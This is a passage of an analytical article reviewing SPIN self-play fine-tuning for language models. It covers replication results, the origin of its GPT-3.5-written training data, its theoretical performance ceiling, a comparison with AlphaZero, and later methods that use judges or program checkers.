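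Li and colleagues offer better statistics because they ran every method with five random seeds. They used 50,000 UltraChat examples and, for SPIN, Chen and colleagues' own code and recommended settings. They tested an instruction-following version of Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen3, a model family Alibaba released in 2025. The table gives the average score over Arc, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande, followed by the GSM8K score. The scores for self-play methods are from after three rounds.

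| Model and tests | Starting model | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, four tests | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 65.70 | 66.67 |
| Mistral-7B, four tests | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 | 64.81 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-14B, four tests | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 | 73.62 | 74.02 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 84.91 | 85.67 | 86.31 | 87.24 | 88.55 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 33.36 | 36.94 | 39.13 | 39.52 | 40.44 |

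On the four-test average, SPIN and SFT score within 0.2 points of each other for all three models. SPIN does better on GSM8K, by 0.6 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.2 for Mistral-7B. Its scores mostly rose over the three rounds, with no sign of collapse. The gains over the starting model are much smaller than in 2024, and smallest for the largest model, at 0.4 points. Qwen3-4B scored 84.91 on GSM8K before this training, more than twice what SPIN achieved with a larger model in 2024.

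SPIN also takes more compute than SFT, so it is less efficient if the two are equally accurate. However, Li and colleagues' main table omits TruthfulQA, where SPIN had its clearest advantage.

All of these re-runs come from researchers who were proposing a replacement for SPIN, and there is some evidence that this affected the results. After three rounds on Mistral-7B, SPACE led SPIN by 5.3 points on GSM8K in its own paper. It led by only 0.4 in Li and colleagues' table, where SPACE was also a baseline. The two groups used different versions of Mistral-7B, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap between their results is a good reason to discount the margins by which new methods beat SPIN. The comparison between SPIN and SFT is less exposed to this problem, because both were baselines and the researchers had no obvious reason to favour either.

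### Images and spreadsheet formulas

In 2024, four of SPIN's five authors extended the method to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They called this version SPIN-Diffusion.

More recently, Xie (2026) adapted SPIN in *Formula SPIN* to train Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to turn requests in ordinary language into spreadsheet formulas. The training procedure closely follows that of Chen and colleagues, including the four iterations of two epochs and the change of λ in the last iteration. Xie reports that plain SPIN fails on this task because many formulas have equivalents. If the reference response is SUM(A1:A5) and the opponent writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, SPIN trains the model away from a correct answer. In another example the roles may be reversed, so the two pairs train the model in opposite directions.

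To fix this, Xie runs both formulas and compares the results. A formula with the wrong result gets full weight as a rejected answer. One with the right result but a different form gets a weight that starts low and rises to at most 0.25 as real errors become rarer. Training skips exact matches and formulas that fail to run. In use, the system also generates several formulas and picks one whose result most of them share.

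The share of answers that exactly matched the reference formula rose by 1.9 points in iteration 0 and by 6.7 points overall, to 74.9%, averaged over three seeds. Gains shrank after iteration 3. The system matched a version trained with DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4.1. It needed no new labels from people or a larger model, but it checked correctness by running the formulas, which SPIN doesn't do, so the result supports self-play combined with a checker more than it supports SPIN alone.

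## What the fixed dataset allows and limits

The claim that SPIN works "without new labels" can mean several things:

- Nobody compares or scores answers. This is true of SPIN, because a script labels each pair by where its answers came from.
- Nobody writes new reference responses. This is true of the main experiment, which used 50,000 examples from a dataset the starting model had already trained on.
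- The model gets no outside supervision at all. This is false, because every training pair contains a reference response.

The opponent's answers reflect only the model's current behavior, so SPIN relies on the reference responses to determine how the model should change. If each reference response were replaced with a second answer from the opponent, both answers in a pair would come from the same distribution. By the symmetry argument behind Theorem 5.2, the main player then couldn't lower its average loss by changing.

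Chen and colleagues mostly keep to the first two meanings, but they also say in their introduction that the model improves "without requiring any direct supervision". This is wrong, because the method trains on 50,000 reference responses.

SPIN needs a dataset of good answers but no preference labels, which, according to Zeng and colleagues, typically cost less to collect. Whoever fine-tuned the model already has such a dataset and can reuse it, paying only for computing. Someone who downloads a model without its training data has to find another dataset. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on UltraChat, for example, the reference responses may well have been new to the models.

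### Who wrote the reference responses

Chen and colleagues call their data human-annotated, but they also note that UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's chat models, accessed through its Turbo APIs.

Ding, Chen and colleagues built UltraChat by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one playing the user and the other answering (*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, 2023). ChatGPT also wrote the opening questions. For the part of the dataset about general knowledge, it listed 30 broad topics and 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then wrote ten questions for each subtopic and ten more based on each of those questions. People designed the process, and some dialogues discuss text from the web, but no person wrote the answers.

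SPIN used a filtered version of the dataset. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) cut the 1.47 million dialogues to about 200,000. A model they had trained on the full set tended to open with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car, so they removed responses of that kind. They report that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the dialogues, and they call training on them *distilled* supervised fine-tuning because a small model learns from a larger one's output.

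SPIN's starting model had already been fine-tuned on dialogues written by GPT-3.5-turbo, and its main experiment trained the model on the same answers again, so the experiment can be seen as a second stage of distillation. SPIN raised the SFT model's MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.78, while Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-3.5-turbo at 7.94. SPIN therefore closed about 42% of the gap to its teacher. This figure is rough because the scores come from separate evaluations and the listed GPT-3.5-turbo may not be the version that wrote the dialogues. The finished Zephyr model, which learned from GPT-4's preferences through DPO, scored 7.34, so SPIN trailed DPO on MT-Bench, although it beat DPO on the leaderboard tests.

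The algorithm would run just as well on answers written by people. In the main result, though, a seven-billion-parameter model moved closer to a stronger model's answers after a first round of imitation had left a gap between the two, so the result doesn't show a weak model becoming strong by itself.

The Southampton example shows how this can reduce accuracy. Far more people there drive to work than take the bus, so the SFT model was probably right to put cars first. After a round of SPIN, the model answered public transport instead. Training had brought it closer to the reference response, which favoured buses, but had probably made it less accurate.

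### The ceiling

According to Theorem 5.2, SPIN's training converges only when the model matches the target distribution. Because that target is fixed, more rounds of training can't give the model a better one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model, and they suggest that a target that changes during training could raise it, perhaps even to a superhuman level. They describe the ceiling as set by human answers, but in their main experiment the target answers came from GPT-3.5-turbo.

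Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating SPIN as imitation learning, and they extend it to methods that replace reference responses with a preference judge. One is self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which three of SPIN's authors helped develop in 2024. The model writes answers, and the judge, a separate preference model, estimates $w$, the probability that a given answer beats the current model's answers.

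In Li and colleagues' account, each answer counts as an expert's with weight $w$ and as an opponent's with weight $1-w$. If $s$ is the answer's score, with a squared penalty to keep it small, the judge maximises

$$w s-(1-w)s-s^2=(2w-1)s-s^2,$$

which peaks at $s=w-\tfrac12$. As in SPIN, the score is $\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_t)$, so the ideal change in an answer's log-probability is $(w-\tfrac12)/\lambda$. With λ = 0.1, an answer that wins 70% of the time should gain 2 nats. Once every answer the model writes wins exactly half the time, nothing moves. The model can't improve in ways that the preference model doesn't recognise.

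Li and colleagues make a similar argument about iterative DPO, in which the judge labels fresh pairs in every round, but their proof contains a mistake. They give the judge a hidden reward $r$ and define the target as the distribution proportional to $e^r$. They then assume that no other distribution has a higher average reward, but always giving the answer with the highest reward would earn more. Each ideal round multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, up to a constant, so the model moves past their target as the rounds continue. Suppose the target odds between two answers are 4 to 1 and the model starts at even odds. With λ = 1, the odds are 4 to 1 after one round, 16 to 1 after two and 64 to 1 after three.

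The method still has a limit, but it is the answer the judge scores highest rather than a distribution over answers. That answer may be better than anything in a dataset, or it may be a mistake that the judge overrates.

Li and colleagues tested for a limit by running SPIF, their variant of SPIN, for six rounds on Qwen3-4B. The average score on ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande rose by 2.4 points in round one, 0.7 in round two and 0.4 in round three, then levelled off. They take this as support for their theory.

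The result fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The paper doesn't report how far the model still was from the target, and a flattened loss or overfitting to the same 50,000 prompts could produce the same curve. A more direct test would be to train a new classifier to distinguish the round-six answers from the reference responses. If it succeeded, the model's training had stalled before reaching the target.

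### What the ceiling leaves open

A model that can at best match the target distribution can still score higher on a test than the answers in that distribution would. Suppose 80% of the target answers to a question are correct. A model that matches the target will be right 80% of the time if it samples its answers. If it always gives the most probable answer, and the correct answer is the most common one, it will be right every time. Always giving the most probable answer can also lower the score. If 60% of the target answers repeat one misconception, the model will be wrong every time.

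The Qwen3-4B results suggest that a model trained on a fixed dataset can outscore the model that wrote the data. Qwen3-4B scored 84.91 on GSM8K before any training on UltraChat, whose answers came from GPT-3.5. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report lists GPT-3.5 at 57.1 on the same test. The test settings differ, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of 28 points. SPIN and SPIF both raised Qwen3-4B's score further, when it should have stayed the same or fallen if GPT-3.5's ability were the limit. Qwen3-4B probably didn't learn any mathematics from GPT-3.5's answers. It may have learned to lay out its own answers more consistently, which would help it use what it had already learned.

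SPIN's benchmark gains suggest that a model may also be able to learn more from a dataset than it has through SFT. Wang and colleagues report that T-SPIN with 50,000 examples does about as well as SFT with all 200,000. The comparison is imperfect because one of the two models they started from had already trained on the full dataset. Their results also show that the model can learn some of what it missed through more SFT.

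These replies support the claim that a model can improve by training again on old data, but not that it can keep improving indefinitely or learn facts absent from both its pretraining and the dataset.

The model may not learn even the facts that are in the dataset. In an example from Li and colleagues, the prompt asks for the best place to try traditional sweets in Jaipur. The reference response names one shop, Laxmi Misthan Bhandar, and gives its location and its history of more than 300 years. The untrained model recommends a market area. After one round of SPIF, the model also names a single shop with a location and a long history, but it names the "Jaipur Sweet Shop" instead. It places the shop on a street corner that it may well have invented. As in the Horsham example, the model learned the form of the reference response but not its content.

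### How AlphaZero's self-play differs

Chen and colleagues describe SPIN's self-play as "akin to AlphaGo Zero", the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi the same way. Both programs had the rules but no human games to learn from.

| Step | AlphaZero | SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the data | The network plays both sides of a game | The opponent answers the dataset's prompts |
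| Choosing the winner | The rules decide who won | The reference response always wins |
| Training | The network learns to predict the winner and to choose the moves that a look-ahead search favoured | The main player learns to score reference responses above the opponent's answers |
| Effect of a better opponent | Winning takes better play | Less difference remains to learn from |
| End point | Perfect play | The target distribution |

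Chen and colleagues also compare SPIN to curriculum learning, in which training examples get harder over time. The main player's task does get harder, but only because the difference it has to find is disappearing. In the earlier example, the target gives a prompt's two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. When the opponent gives them 0.5 each, the best possible judge can pick out the reference response in 65% of pairs. That falls to 55% when the opponent reaches 0.7 and 0.3, and to 50%, or chance, when it matches the target.

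In AlphaZero, the two sides are equally strong at every stage, but the result of each game still depends on how they play. Better play by one side exposes mistakes by the other that a weaker player would have missed. The process doesn't use human play, so human ability doesn't limit it.

For its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind trained a second network to imitate the games of human experts. This network predicted professional players' moves better than the self-play network did, but lost to it. SPIN measures success by closeness to the examples and has no separate measure like winning the game. By SPIN's measure, the network that imitated experts would be the better of the two.

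### Replacing the fixed target

Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, so a judge can improve a model more than a set of examples can. Zeng and colleagues say that SPIN recovers a "demonstration-level policy", meaning a model about as good as the examples. They credit reward models and reinforcement learning with helping models find answers better than those in the SFT data.

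SPPO gets its judgements from a separate preference model. In self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in January 2024, the model being trained judges its own answers and learns from those judgements through iterative DPO. Its judgements can improve during training, so the target is no longer fixed. But they can also get worse, and repeated training may amplify the errors because nothing outside the model corrects them.

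Training needs no judge when a program can check the answers. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, uses such a check, although it carries SPIN's name. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, a rule ranks them, and the model trains with the DPO loss on pairs of its own answers, with the higher-ranked answer in each pair as the preferred one. This is a different method from SPIN, so its results shouldn't count as evidence for or against the original.

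verl presents the recipe as a way to explore Chen and colleagues' proposal of a changing target, which is reasonable, since the preferred answers can get better as the model does. It still needs outside information. The example uses GSM8K, where a rule can compare the model's final answer with the known one. A known final answer is a label too, but a less restrictive one than a reference response, because it accepts any solution that arrives at the right number. The limit is now the set of problems. Once the model solves them all, a rule that checks only the final number has nothing left to rank.

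*Absolute Zero* (2025) removes that limit by having the model invent small programming tasks and try to solve them, with a Python interpreter checking the results. The model is rewarded for setting tasks that it can solve only some of the time, so the tasks can get harder as it improves. This is much closer to AlphaZero than SPIN is, because the rules of the programming language determine which answers are correct. A proof checker could check answers in the same way in mathematics. The approach is harder to apply to most of what UltraChat covers, such as advice or creative writing, where no program can determine which answer is better.

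Li and colleagues say that existing self-play methods for language models can't improve without limit, but they analyse only methods that imitate a dataset or a preference judge. Their argument doesn't apply to a model that sets its own problems and has an interpreter check the answers. Such a model could still stop improving for other reasons, such as running out of useful problems it can invent.
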